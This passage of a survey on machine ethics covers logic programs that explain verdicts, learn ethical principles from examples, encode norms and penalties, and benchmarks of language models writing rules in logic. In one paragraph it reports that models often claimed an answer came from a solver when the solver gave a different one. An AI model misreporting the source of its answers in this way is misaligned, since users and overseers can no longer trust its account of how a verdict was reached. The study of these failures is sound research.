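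Each such question requires another run of the planner, which can take much longer than checking the original plan. The supervisor also has to think of the alternative. The answer about Frank contains little beyond the labels the designer assigned and does not explain what is wrong with exploiting his affection. Still, a supervisor who suspects there is a better plan can find out without rewriting the program.

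### Explanations that survive new facts

When rules are defeasible, a reason that is sufficient now may fail once new facts are added. *Stable Normative Explanations* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2022) calls an explanation stable if the conclusion still follows whatever consistent facts are added. In the six-line program, the fact that a lie prevents a murder stably explains why it is permissible, since no rule can cancel an excuse. But the fact that a lie deceives someone does not stably explain why it is impermissible, because the lie may turn out to prevent a murder.

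They use defeasible deontic logic, which has rules for obligations and permissions and a ranking that settles conflicts between them. In their main example, the law forbids credit activities without a licence but permits them for employees of a company that holds one. Being such an employee explains a person's permission, but this explanation is not stable. If the person turns out to have failed to pay a debt, the rules classify them as insolvent and therefore ban them from credit activities, and the ban outranks the employee's permission.

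Governatori and colleagues list holding a licence oneself as a stable explanation, but under the printed rules it is not stable either, because the rule for licence holders does not outrank the ban. When two conflicting rules apply and neither outranks the other, neither conclusion follows, so an insolvent licence holder also loses the permission. Adding one priority would fix the example, but the oversight shows that stability is hard to judge by eye, even with only seven rules.

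A program can derive all the conclusions of a defeasible deontic theory in polynomial time, but deciding whether an explanation is stable is co-NP-complete. To confirm stability, a program may have to check every possible set of further facts.

### Justifying the outcome of a vote

Research on voting is a useful comparison because its justifications include principles as well as facts. Boixel and de Haan (2021), in *On the Complexity of Finding Justifications for Collective Decisions*, consider a group that has voted and wants to know why a particular outcome is reasonable. A justification cites general principles and applies them to the ballots cast. For example, the Pareto principle excludes an option if there is another option that every voter prefers.

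Together, the applications must force the outcome under every voting rule that satisfies them, and each must be needed to do so. At least one voting rule must also satisfy all the principles the justification cites. Otherwise, someone could justify any outcome by citing principles that contradict each other. An ethical explanation that combined several principles would need a similar safeguard.

The cost depends on how the principles are written:

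| Question | Every application written out | General principles with "for all" |
|---|---|---|
| Is this justification correct? | DP-complete | NEXP-hard |
| Does any justification exist? | Σ2p-complete | NEXP-hard |

NEXP is like NP, except that proofs can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. General principles make the problem harder because a short principle can cover an enormous number of cases. With ten voters and three options, there are 282,475,248 possible collections of ballots, counting elections in which only some of the ten vote. The results for written-out principles match those for ethical formulas, where recognising a minimal reason is DP-complete and finding a shortest one is Σ2p-complete.

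Boixel and de Haan also look for easier cases. If every principle is written out and concerns only one collection of ballots, a program can find and check justifications in polynomial time. But many attractive principles compare two collections, for example by requiring that the outcome stay the same if two voters swap ballots, and finding a justification is then still NP-hard. This is a problem for a method meant to reassure non-experts, who should be able to check the justification they receive.

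### Correct reasons from a questionable model

The designer's choices can change both a verdict and its explanation. In HERA's trolley model, pulling the lever and refraining both have a utility of 0, so deontology permits both. Lindner and Möllney point out that many textbooks say deontology forbids pulling the lever. A designer can reproduce this verdict by assigning a negative utility to pulling the lever. Lindner and Möllney consider this justified if the designer thinks pulling the lever and causing the death are the same thing.

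If pulling the lever has a utility of −1, HERA would explain that pulling it is impermissible because it is bad. This explanation is correct in the sense that the verdict follows from the model, and it is both sufficient and necessary. But it does not explain why pulling the lever is bad, because the answer lies in the designer's view of what the action is. Correctly deriving a verdict from a model does not show that the model is right.

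The explanation under do-no-harm also depends on how the designer writes the equation for person 1's death. In the model, person 1 dies if the bystander does not pull the lever (d1 := not a1). A designer could instead write that person 1 dies if the bystander refrains (d1 := a2). Both equations predict the same deaths, because the bystander always either pulls or refrains. But under the second equation, refraining is a but-for cause of person 1's death, so do-no-harm forbids refraining as well as pulling. HERA's short, natural explanation that refraining does not cause the death therefore relies on a convention that omissions never cause anything. The explanation leaves out this convention, which many people would accept and many would not.

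An explanation can also fail because the listener lacks background knowledge. Someone who has never heard of the do-no-harm principle may be told that pulling the lever causes person 2's death and still ask why that makes the action impermissible. Lindner and Möllney leave open whether the program should add information or answer such questions in a dialogue.

In some situations, no reason derived from these principles would be appropriate. Lindner and Möllney cite the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of visiting a friend in hospital. HERA could truthfully explain that the visit is permissible because visiting is not bad, or because it causes no harm. Either answer would hurt the friend, since a good visitor comes because they care about the friend. A designer could add a value for friendship to the model, but a visitor who came only to promote that value would still not be acting out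 of care for the friend.

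## Learning ethical rules from examples instead of writing them

The programs described so far apply moral rules that a designer has written. A program can instead search for rules that reproduce collected judgments on particular cases. Inductive logic programming (ILP) starts with background facts, positive examples (where a conclusion should hold) and negative examples (where it should not). It then searches for rules that, together with the facts, yield the conclusion in every positive example and in no negative one.

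Suppose a trainer describes three statements as follows:

```
deceives(s1).
deceives(s2).   prevents(s2, murder).
honest(s3).
```

The trainer judges s1 impermissible and the other two permissible. The rule "impermissible(A) if deceives(A)" covers s1, but it also covers s2, so the program has to add a condition:

```
impermissible(A) :- deceives(A), not prevents(A, murder).
```

This has the same effect as the handwritten rules about lying, but a program found it. The designer still has to limit the search with mode declarations, which list the conclusions and conditions a rule may contain. If "prevents" is not on the list, no rule can separate s1 from s2.

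Dyoub and colleagues recommend ILP for machine ethics because it can learn from few examples, and judged cases are scarce in this field. An early system, MedEthEx by Anderson, Anderson and Armen, learned to resolve a type of medical dilemma with 18 possible combinations of three duties. Four training cases were enough to produce a principle that covered the rest.

### Principles made of lower bounds

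Anderson and Anderson (2014) present *GenEth*, a program that builds ethical principles in dialogue with ethicists. They assume that an agent has several duties, any of which can give way to others. Each action gets a vector with one whole number per duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. To compare two actions, the program subtracts the second action's vector from the first's. A principle is a set of alternatives, each with lower bounds for these differences. The first action is preferable if the differences meet all the bounds in at least one alternative.

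Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A patient refuses a medicine, and a robot can either notify a nurse or wait.

| | Prevent harm | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | 1 | −2 |
| Wait | −1 | 1 |
| Notify minus wait | 2 | −3 |
| Wait minus notify | −2 | 3 |

Suppose the principle has two alternatives:

- **A:** Prevent harm ≥ 2.
- **B:** Prevent harm ≥ −1 and respect autonomy ≥ 1.

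Notifying meets A. Waiting meets neither alternative, because B does not allow harm prevention to fall by 2. The robot should therefore notify the nurse. If the medicine mattered less, so that waiting scored 0 for preventing harm, notifying would score 1 higher than waiting on preventing harm and 3 lower on autonomy. Waiting would then meet B, and notifying would meet neither alternative. Under A, a large enough gain in preventing harm outweighs any loss of autonomy. The hand-set weights in the medical example do not work this way.

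### Learning from six driving cases

Anderson and Anderson illustrate the method with a car that can take control from its driver. The car's duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. The numbers below are the preferred action's score minus the other action's score.

| Case | Preferred action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
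|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver changes lanes to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The driver weaves in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. The driver brakes for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
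| 5. The driver is speeding greatly for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. The driver is not braking for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Each case also provides a negative example, with all the signs reversed. GenEth starts with the lowest possible bounds, under which every action is preferable to every other. It then raises the bounds until they exclude the negative examples. After case 1, a single bound is enough: autonomy ≥ −1. But case 2 has an autonomy difference of −2, so GenEth adds a second alternative, lane ≥ 1. The two alternatives already cover case 3. After all six cases, there are five alternatives:

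1. Lane ≥ 1.
2. Collision ≥ 1.
3. Harm ≥ 1.
4. Speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1.
5. Lane, autonomy, speed and harm all ≥ −1.

The designer does not have to fix the duties and scales at the start. If two cases have the same numbers but opposite judgments, GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to name a further relevant feature or use a wider scale. After Case 4, for example, the scales for collisions and harm went from ±1 to ±2. This makes the specification easier to build up, although the ethicist still decides which feature was missing.

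GenEth also links each alternative to the training cases that satisfy it. A car that takes control from a speeding driver could therefore justify this by citing the fourth alternative and case 5. The published description mistakenly links case 1 to the fourth alternative and case 5 to the fifth, which should be swapped according to the numbers. A car using the published links would justify taking control from a speeding driver by citing a case in which the driver changed lanes.

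### What the six cases leave open

Several principles can fit the same few examples. Suppose a driver leaves the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would steer the car back towards the pedestrian. Taking control might score (−1, 1, −1, 0, −1) on the five duties, and leaving the driver in control (1, −1, 1, 0, 1). These numbers are invented, but they use the same scales. Subtracting the second score from the first gives (−2, 2, −2, 0, −2). All the principles in the next table agree with the ethicist on all six training cases.

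| Principle | Verdict on the pedestrian case |
|---|---|
| The five learned alternatives | None: taking control meets alternative 1, and leaving the driver in control meets 2 and 3 |
| The same, but alternative 1 also requires harm ≥ −1 | Leave the driver in control |
| A weighted sum with weights 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 | Leave the driver in control (−4 for taking control) |
| A weighted sum with weights 1, 6, 1, 1, 2 | Take control (4 for taking control) |

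Anderson and Anderson report an earlier proof that fixed weights cannot capture how duties interact in general. The six driving cases do not show this, since either set of weights fits them. GenEth's result depends on its policy of raising bounds only as far as the examples require. The learned principle allows lane-keeping to outweigh a person's safety because no example ruled that out.

An ethicist could fix this by adding the pedestrian case, and GenEth can suggest what type of case to add. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover every situation an assisted-driving system might encounter. But someone still has to notice the gap, just as a designer who writes rules by hand has to anticipate exceptions.

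To test the learned principles, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists agreed with GenEth on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and on each question a majority agreed with it. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were training cases, and for those the test mainly shows whether other ethicists share the judgments used to train the program.

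Anderson and Anderson hold that principles should come from a consensus of ethicists and that machines should not make decisions that ethicists disagree about. This limits the risk of a machine learning one person's opinions, but it also excludes the judgments of everyone who isn't an ethicist, including patients, who might score a loss of autonomy quite differently.

### An eldercare robot that cites its principle

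A value-driven agent uses a learned principle to choose each of its actions. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes one that assists an elderly patient. It has six actions, seven duties and ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery" and "refused medication". Its principle has ten alternatives.

In their example, the robot is fully charged and has reminded the patient to take a medicine, but the patient has refused. The table shows the four actions that satisfy at least one duty. It omits three duties, on which all four actions score 0.

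| Action | Stay ready for use | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that the robot will notify an overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for another task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Warning respects the patient's autonomy more than notifying does and is otherwise equal, so the robot prefers to warn. To compare warning with charging, it uses the seventh alternative, which requires a gain of at least 1 in preventing harm and allows large losses in readiness and autonomy. Warning gains 2 in preventing harm and loses 1 each in readiness and autonomy, so it is preferable. Warning is also preferable to looking for another task, so the robot warns the patient.

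Liao and colleagues turn these comparisons into arguments that can attack each other. The argument for charging is that it satisfies a duty. Warning and the seventh alternative together attack that argument, and nothing attacks warning. The robot can therefore explain that it did not charge because preventing harm mattered more than staying ready, even with some loss of autonomy. The explanation can leave out doing good because the two actions score the same on it.

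This contrasts two actions without the heavier search for logical reasons described in the previous section. But the explanation ends with the seventh alternative and does not justify it. GenEth's links to training cases could help, but Liao and colleagues leave a formal account of those links to future work, so their robot cannot yet cite the cases behind its rule.

The verdict also depends on the scores, which a decision tree calculates from the robot's perceptions. A program learned the tree from examples that the project's ethicist supplied, so the ethicist's judgment affects both the scores and the preferences between actions. If notifying the overseer scored 2 instead of 1 for preventing harm, perhaps because the overseer could persuade the patient, the seventh alternative would rank notifying above warning, and the robot would call the overseer without warning the patient.

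Ties like the one in the pedestrian case also occur in the published numbers. When the battery is low, charging scores 2 for readiness. Charging is then preferable to looking for another task under the ninth alternative, but the reverse is true under the fourth. Liao and colleagues overlook this when they state that the comparisons stay the same. The tie doesn't change the robot's choice in their example because warning still ranks first, but a robot with only these two options would have no ethical reason to choose one over the other.

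### Learning which answers a chatbot should avoid

Codes of conduct for customer service ask for honesty and empathy but rarely explain what these require in a particular conversation. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi propose that a chatbot learn the missing rules from examples. They write one rule by hand, which makes it unethical to give a customer an incorrect answer:

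```
unethical(V) :- not_correct(V), answer(V).
```

They also write the mode declarations. The conditions they list are that an answer lacks supporting evidence, spreads a false belief or exploits emotions. A trainer then enters short dialogues, states which conditions hold and labels the answers. The program ILED revises its rules as new dialogues arrive:

| Dialogue | Facts about the answer | Trainer's label | Learned rules afterwards |
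|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No evidence for a claim that a product is a healthy way to lose weight | Unethical | Every answer is unethical |
| 2 | Has supporting evidence | Not unethical | Answers without supporting evidence are unethical |
| 3 | Exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical | No change |
| 4 | Exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | Not unethical | Answers without supporting evidence, and answers that spread a false belief, are unethical |

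The first rule is absurdly broad because the program has not yet seen an acceptable answer. The second dialogue corrects this. After the fourth, the learned rules are:

```
unethical(X) :- answer(X), not_supportEvidence(X).
unethical(X) :- answer(X), spreadFalseBelief(X).
```

By the procedure as described, the second of these should already have appeared after dialogue 3, which the earlier rule does not cover.

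At this stage, the rules allow a chatbot to exploit a customer's emotions as long as it says nothing false or unsupported. Yet the same paper says it is unethical to manipulate customers by evoking fear or sadness. The trainer cannot teach the difference between manipulation and a harmless emotional appeal, because the available condition, "exploits emotions", covers both. A designer would have to add a new condition, and so would need to know in advance roughly what the rule should be.

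During training, a person also tells the program whether an answer spreads a false belief. Recognising such an answer is arguably harder than learning that it is unethical. Berreby and colleagues made a similar criticism of programs that relied on the programmer to label intentional killings. The researchers who used ILED ran it only on a small set of examples and left testing in real conversations to future work.

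### Turning descriptions into facts

Language models could supply such facts, since they can translate ordinary sentences into formulas. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) uses one to translate short stories. For example, "Sam moved to the bathroom" becomes a fact stating that Sam went to the bathroom. The model also drafts the mode declarations, which Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi wrote by hand. A solver then answers a question about the story. If the answer is wrong, an ILP program learns a rule that would have given the right one. This automates much of the preparation, but the rules concern common sense rather than ethics, and someone still has to provide the correct answers.

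Professional ethics cases require richer descriptions. *ProEthica*, by Rauch and Weber, uses language models to extract nine kinds of components, including roles, obligations, actions and constraints, so that an ethics committee can compare a new case with earlier decisions. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), a user describes a fact or rule in plain English and a model proposes a formal version, which a conventional program checks for validity. This check can reject malformed rules but may miss well-formed ones that have the wrong meaning.

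### How accurately language models write rules

The most detailed measurements come from law, where written rules and correct answers are easier to find than in ethics. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) gave language models statutes or airline policies, along with the facts of a case, and had them write a program to compute the answer in Prolog, an older logic programming language. OpenAI's o3 had the best result on the hardest tax calculations, at 44.4%. It scored 90.8% on airline baggage fees when the prompt included worked examples and 18.5% without them.

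Dou and colleagues also classified the errors in cases where three OpenAI models failed on every attempt. These are the results for prompts with worked examples:

| Task | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Arithmetic or thresholds | Programming bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax amounts | 31% | 42% | 22% | 6% |
| Airline fees | None | None | 100% | None |
| State housing law | 96.8% | None | None | 3.2% |
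| Immigration appeals | 42.6% | 11.5% | None | 42.3% |

In housing law, almost all of the models' errors came from applying the wrong legal rule, while in tax law the most common error was recording the facts incorrectly. Many of the faulty programs ran without an error message. Writing a program was not always better than answering directly. All eight general-purpose models scored higher with Prolog on housing law, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 41.2% of the hard tax calculations right without Prolog and about 22% with it.

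In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to translate clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic. The solver Z3 then determined whether a clause entailed a given statement, contradicted it or did neither. Accuracy was 74.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 42% and 60% for the other models. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48%.

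One typical error was inventing premises. When a clause required the parties to return materials on request, the translation added permissions and continuing obligations that the clause did not contain. In a moral program, such a premise could excuse an action that the designer meant to forbid.

All five models scored higher when they themselves worked out the answer from the formulas, with Claude reaching 83%. But they often presented an answer as the solver's output when the solver gave a different one, in 15.3% to 52.5% of cases depending on the model. A user who wants a justification computed from the same formulas as the verdict therefore has to run the solver separately.

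Some of the difficulty is inherent in the task. Two human annotators agreed on only 81% of the examples, mostly because they differed over which unstated assumptions a reader may make. Moral principles usually leave even more unstated than contracts do.

Exceptions are also hard to encode. In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025), language models encoded an insurance policy in Prolog ten times and used each version to assess nine claims. One model made mistakes with exclusions in several trials, and the quality of its encodings varied considerably between trials. Moral rules have many exceptions, so one successful translation is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

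Newer models will probably make fewer of these errors, and published scores can go out of date within weeks. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 judged 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented spacecraft law with nested exceptions. A month later, most of the failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. Simpson and colleagues therefore use language models only to write the rules and have a solver apply them, so verdicts stay the same until somebody changes the rules.

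Their solver agreed with the benchmark's formal rules in all 225 scenarios, but this shows only that it applied those rules consistently. A better test used 949 cases from an existing legal benchmark, on which the system was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models. The three authors work for Aethis, which is deploying the system. They claim only to have moved the uncertainty into the written rules, which experts can inspect and test before anyone relies on them.

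### Drafting moral rules for a planner

Researchers have also begun to use language models to write moral specifications. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model extracted dilemmas from passages of text and wrote the competing duties as constraints for Z3. The prompt included an instruction to make the duties mutually exclusive where possible, for example by requiring X for one duty and not-X for the other. A contradiction the solver finds may therefore reflect this instruction as much as the passage.

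*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) involves a person at every stage. The user describes a planning problem and names general principles, such as beneficence or privacy. A language model then proposes rules for that situation and explains them. For a self-driving car, beneficence might justify an unauthorised shortcut if a passenger urgently needs a hospital, but not on a leisure trip. The user edits the rules and rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. The model translates the result into code, which the user checks before an ordinary planner runs it.

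In an earlier evaluation of the method with one model, code generation succeeded 82.2% of the time, but that figure does not measure whether the rules were morally sensible. Zhong and colleagues concede that the prototype may need a lot of human intervention, and that most of its intended users are unlikely to know the planning language they have to check. The ratings from 1 to 5 are also weights set by hand, which GenEth was designed to avoid.

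The system shows the new plan next to one made without the ethical rules, so users can judge the rules' effect without reading the code. This helps with the current case, but users can miss a faulty rule if it does not change that plan.

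## Agents that cannot comply with every norm

An agent may be unable to follow all of its rules, whether a person wrote them or a program learned them. Two rules can require incompatible actions, or the agent may already have broken one rule and need to know what to do next. The Robin Hood agent settled conflicts by ranking whole ethical principles. The models in this section instead work with individual norms, which are rules that make something obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

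### Jones and his neighbours

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its best-known version, standard deontic logic, has an operator O, where "O p" means that p is obligatory. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), give the usual definitions of the other two operators: p is forbidden if O ¬p is true, and permitted if O ¬p is false. An obligation is true if its content holds in every acceptable world, meaning every way things could go in which all obligations are met. Two principles of this logic matter here:

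- **K:** If O(p → q) and O p are true, then O q is true.
- **D:** If O p is true, then O ¬p is false.

A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when somebody violates another obligation. The standard example, which Roderick Chisholm introduced in 1963, has four premises:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: O go.
2. It ought to be the case that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming: O(go → tell).
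3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬go → O ¬tell.
4. Jones does not go: ¬go.

These premises contradict each other under principles K and D, although they seem compatible. By K, the first two imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming. The last two imply that he ought not to, and D rules out having both obligations. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, including that Jones ought to rob his neighbours.

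The contradiction comes from combining two ways of deriving an obligation from a conditional norm. Deontic detachment starts from another obligation, so if Jones ought to go, and ought to tell his neighbours if he goes, then he ought to tell them. Factual detachment starts from a fact, in this case that Jones is not going, and concludes that he ought not to say that he is. Both seem reasonable. While Jones is still deciding, he should plan to go and to tell his neighbours. Once he is certain to stay at home, announcing a visit would only make things worse.

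Some logicians have tried to avoid the contradiction by assigning the obligations to different times. This does not work for a variant about a dog, because all its obligations apply at the same moment. In this variant, there is a dog, although there ought to be no dog. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, and if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign.

### Norms as constraints on acceptable worlds

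Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, write norms as integrity constraints, which can reject an answer set but cannot add a conclusion to it. The constraint ":- not p." makes p obligatory by rejecting every answer set without p, and ":- q, not p." makes p obligatory if q holds. Because people do violate obligations, the designer can also give a constraint a condition that switches it off. This is their program for Jones:

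```
-go :- not go, not -go.
:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
-go.
```

The first line expresses the obligation to go. It works like the rule "p if not p", which has no answer set. If neither go nor -go has other support, the line rules out the answer set, but it has no effect once another rule or fact establishes -go. The next two lines are the conditional obligations, and the last is the fact that Jones stays at home. If the solver may assume either tell or -tell, the only acceptable world contains -go and -tell, meaning that Jones stays at home and does not announce a visit.

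No contradiction arises because the program never derives an obligation as a statement. It only checks worlds against constraints. Gupta and colleagues show the two kinds of detachment in the same form:

```
% factual detachment          % deontic detachment
:- p, not q.                  :- p, not q.
p.                            :- not p.
```

On the left, p is a fact, so every acceptable world must contain q. On the right, a second constraint requires p, and any world that satisfies it must also contain q. In Jones's case, the last line of the program cancels the obligation to go, so deontic detachment does not apply. In the dog example, the same method gives the correct result that there should be a sign.

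The program is very short, but it loses much of what an obligation means. Suppose Jones has not decided, so the designer removes the last line and lets the solver assume go or -go. Gupta and colleagues report two acceptable worlds: Jones goes and tells his neighbours, or he does neither. The program does not rank the first above the second. Its first line now requires only that Jones either goes or does not go, so an agent that used the program to choose an action could stay at home.

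The encoding also treats violations and exceptions alike. In another example, eating with your fingers is forbidden, but if someone serves you asparagus, you must eat it with your fingers. Being served asparagus cancels the ban in the same way that staying at home cancels Jones's obligation, even though only Jones has done something wrong.

A longer program, about returning a borrowed car, gives the conditions names such as "fail_to_return_by_noon", which suggest a record of violations. But its rules derive this failure whenever the borrower falls ill before noon. If the borrower fell ill at 8 and still returned the car at 10, the program would derive that they had failed to return it by noon.

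A designer must also foresee every violation. If Jones stays home but says he is coming, the program has no answer set, because nothing disables the third line. The same happens in Forrester's paradox, where killing is forbidden but a person who kills ought to kill gently. The program can represent a gentle killing but not a brutal one.

Permission fits the method least well. In standard deontic logic, p is permitted if it holds in at least one acceptable world, but a constraint applies to each answer set separately. Gupta and colleagues translate the permission as ":- -p.", which rejects every answer set in which p is explicitly false. A driver who may park somewhere but chooses not to would therefore violate the permission.

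Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter use weak constraints, which the solver may break for a penalty. Each has a weight and a priority level, and the solver looks for the answer sets with the lowest total weight of broken constraints, comparing the highest level first. For Jones, a designer could replace the first line with ":~ not go. [1]", which adds a penalty of 1 if he does not go. If Jones is free to choose, the best answer set is the one in which he goes and tells his neighbours. If he stays at home, the solver still finds that he should not announce a visit, and the penalty of 1 records the broken obligation.

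### Planning with penalties

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, apply weak constraints to plans. They have in mind agents with urgent goals, such as rescue, that may be achievable only by breaking some rules. They extend AOPL, a language for permissions and obligations that Gelfond and Lobo designed in 2008, and translate it into ASP. In their main example, a self-driving car moves between 14 locations in a small city. One of its rules is:

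```
r6(L): obl(stop(L)) if pedestrians_are_crossing(L)
penalty(r6(L), 3)
```

The car must stop at location L if pedestrians are crossing there, and incurs 3 points at each time step at which it fails to. Ignoring a stop sign costs 2 points, and speeding costs between 1 and 3. Three general rules record the penalties. The first covers forbidden actions and, in simplified form, reads:

```
add_penalty(R,P,T) :- applies(R,T), forbids(R,A),
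                      occurs(A,T), penalty(R,P).
```

If rule R applies at time step T and forbids action A, but the plan includes A at that step, the program adds R's penalty P. It also adds penalties when the plan omits an obligatory action or includes one that the agent is obliged not to take. If a stronger rule overrides R, R does not apply and the agent incurs no penalty. The program therefore separates exceptions from violations, unlike the program about asparagus. The designer can also see which rules a plan breaks.

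The designer declares whether the situation is an emergency. In an emergency, the solver minimises travel time first and uses penalties only to break ties. Otherwise, it minimises penalties first. For a journey from location 6 to location 10, Tummala and Inclezan report these plans:

| | Emergency | No emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 6, 8, 7, 9, 10 | 6, 11, 12, 14, 13, 10 |
| Violations | One "Do not enter" sign, four speed limits | None |
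| Penalty | 15 | 0 |
| Time units | 30 | 67 |

In the slower plan, the car also waits at location 14 for a stopped school bus.

The emergency plan does not look optimal under the printed rules. The car drives two of its four stretches at 45 mph, which takes 10 time units each, but any speed above 55 mph would reduce that to 5. The penalty would stay the same, because 45 mph is already 30 mph over the limit on both stretches and the highest speeding penalty starts at 20 mph over. A plan with a time of 20 and a penalty of 15 should therefore be better. Perhaps the program contains a further limit on speed that the paper does not mention.

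The experiments compare the new framework with an earlier one by Harders and Inclezan, which ignored the rules in emergencies and looked for the plan with the fewest steps. The times are for an ordinary laptop processor. The third column shows a later version that skips rules about actions the agent cannot perform at that moment.

| Test | With penalties | With penalties, improved | Earlier framework |
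|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between rooms, 14 scenarios | 0.2–0.4 s | Not reported | 2.3–3.4 s |
| Traffic with 6 possible speeds, 10 scenarios | 3.6–5.5 s | 2.6–3.4 s | 0.6–1.8 s |
| Traffic with 11 possible speeds, 3 scenarios | 12.6–18.6 s | 4.5–6.0 s | 0.6–1.2 s |

Traffic scenarios take longer to solve because the solver has to choose a speed for every stretch of road as well as a route. In one scenario, going from six possible speeds to eight increased the time from 3.9 to 10 seconds. These times would be too long for a moving car, even though none of the new framework's traffic plans has more than six steps. But the extra computation improves the plans. In one emergency, the car drove through a group of pedestrians under the earlier framework's plan and stopped for them under the new one's.

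### Is a penalty a measure of wrongness or a price?

Tummala and Inclezan want penalties to serve two purposes. The first is to help policymakers predict how people will behave, because people often weigh the penalty for breaking a rule against the benefit. For this purpose, a penalty should measure what the violator stands to lose. The second is to guide an agent that has to break some rule, and for this a penalty should measure how wrong the violation is.

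In the traffic example, the points work more like prices. Once the car is 20 mph over the limit, driving even faster adds no points. The points also depend on how the designer draws the map. Speeding along one stretch of road incurs up to 3 points, but if the designer adds a location halfway, the same drive incurs up to 6. Failing to stop at a crossing incurs the same number of points whether one person or ten are on it.

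Tummala and Inclezan recognise that penalty points are not enough when people could get hurt. They raise the penalty for endangering pedestrians or schoolchildren to 50 and add an integrity constraint that rejects any plan with such a penalty. The number 50 only identifies the rules to which the constraint applies. If every available plan would endanger somebody, the agent gets no plan. For trolley cases, they suggest replacing the constraint with a weak one at a higher priority level than time and ordinary penalties. Both versions treat harm to people as serious through the structure of the program rather than the size of the penalty.

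An older form of this problem arises from the logician Alan Ross Anderson's 1958 proposal to define an obligation as something whose violation necessarily leads to a sanction. As Gupta and colleagues note, some obligations, such as being kind to strangers, have no sanction attached. An agent that only minimised penalties would ignore such an obligation until someone assigned a penalty to violating it.

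An agent that incurs a penalty also owes nothing further, whereas a moral violation often creates new duties, such as apologising or repairing the damage. The penalties do not generate these duties, though a designer could add them as further policy rules.

Alternatively, norms can change what an agent wants. In *Logic and Games for Ethical Agents in Normative Multi-agent Systems*, Sun and Robaldo use norms to classify an agent's strategies. The classification then changes the agent's preferences in a way that depends on whether the agent is moral, amoral, negatively impartial or positively impartial. This separates what the norms require from how much the agent cares about them. The traffic program's emergency setting has a similar function, but it is very blunt, because saving one unit of time in an emergency justifies any number of ordinary violations.

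Tummala and Inclezan call their approach utilitarian and plan to develop better penalties with ethicists. This could make the penalties more defensible, but someone would still have to justify giving the same penalty for passing a "Do not enter" sign as for driving 20 mph too fast.

### Norms that depend on what an agent believes

The traffic program assumes that the car knows which rules apply. Suppose instead that an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind and the car should move right to let it pass, but it cannot tell whether a cyclist is on its right. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, combine norms with doxastic logic, the logic of belief. A designer can then distinguish two bans:

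- Moving right is forbidden if the car believes that a cyclist is there.
- Moving right is forbidden if the car cannot rule out that a cyclist is there.

If the car has no belief either way, only the second ban applies. The choice between the two bans determines how much evidence the car needs before it may move.

The agent chooses the decision whose violated norms have the lowest total weight. In the main example, the duty to make way has a weight of 1, and the ban on moving right when a cyclist is there has a weight of 2. The car knows about the emergency vehicle but has no belief about the cyclist.

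| Decision | Cost with a cyclist | Cost without a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Do not move | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Engesser and Ciabattoni compare decisions by their worst cases, so the car does not move, even though moving right would be better if there were no cyclist. They reject averaging over the two possibilities because these may not be equally likely. Their objection is fair, but their rule gives a one-in-a-million chance of a cyclist as much weight as a near certainty.

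They also prove that the best decision given the agent's beliefs is the best one given the facts when the norms' conditions refer only to the agent's own beliefs, the agent has a definite belief about whether each norm exists, and its beliefs are true. In the revised example, the car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it cannot rule one out. Not moving now has a penalty of 0 given either the car's beliefs or the facts, even if the road on the right is empty.

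The agreement comes partly from redefining what counts as a violation. The emergency vehicle is still stuck behind the car, but the car has broken no norm. A car that never checked for cyclists could always comply this way. The logic cannot express an obligation to have a particular belief, so a designer would need to add a separate duty to look.

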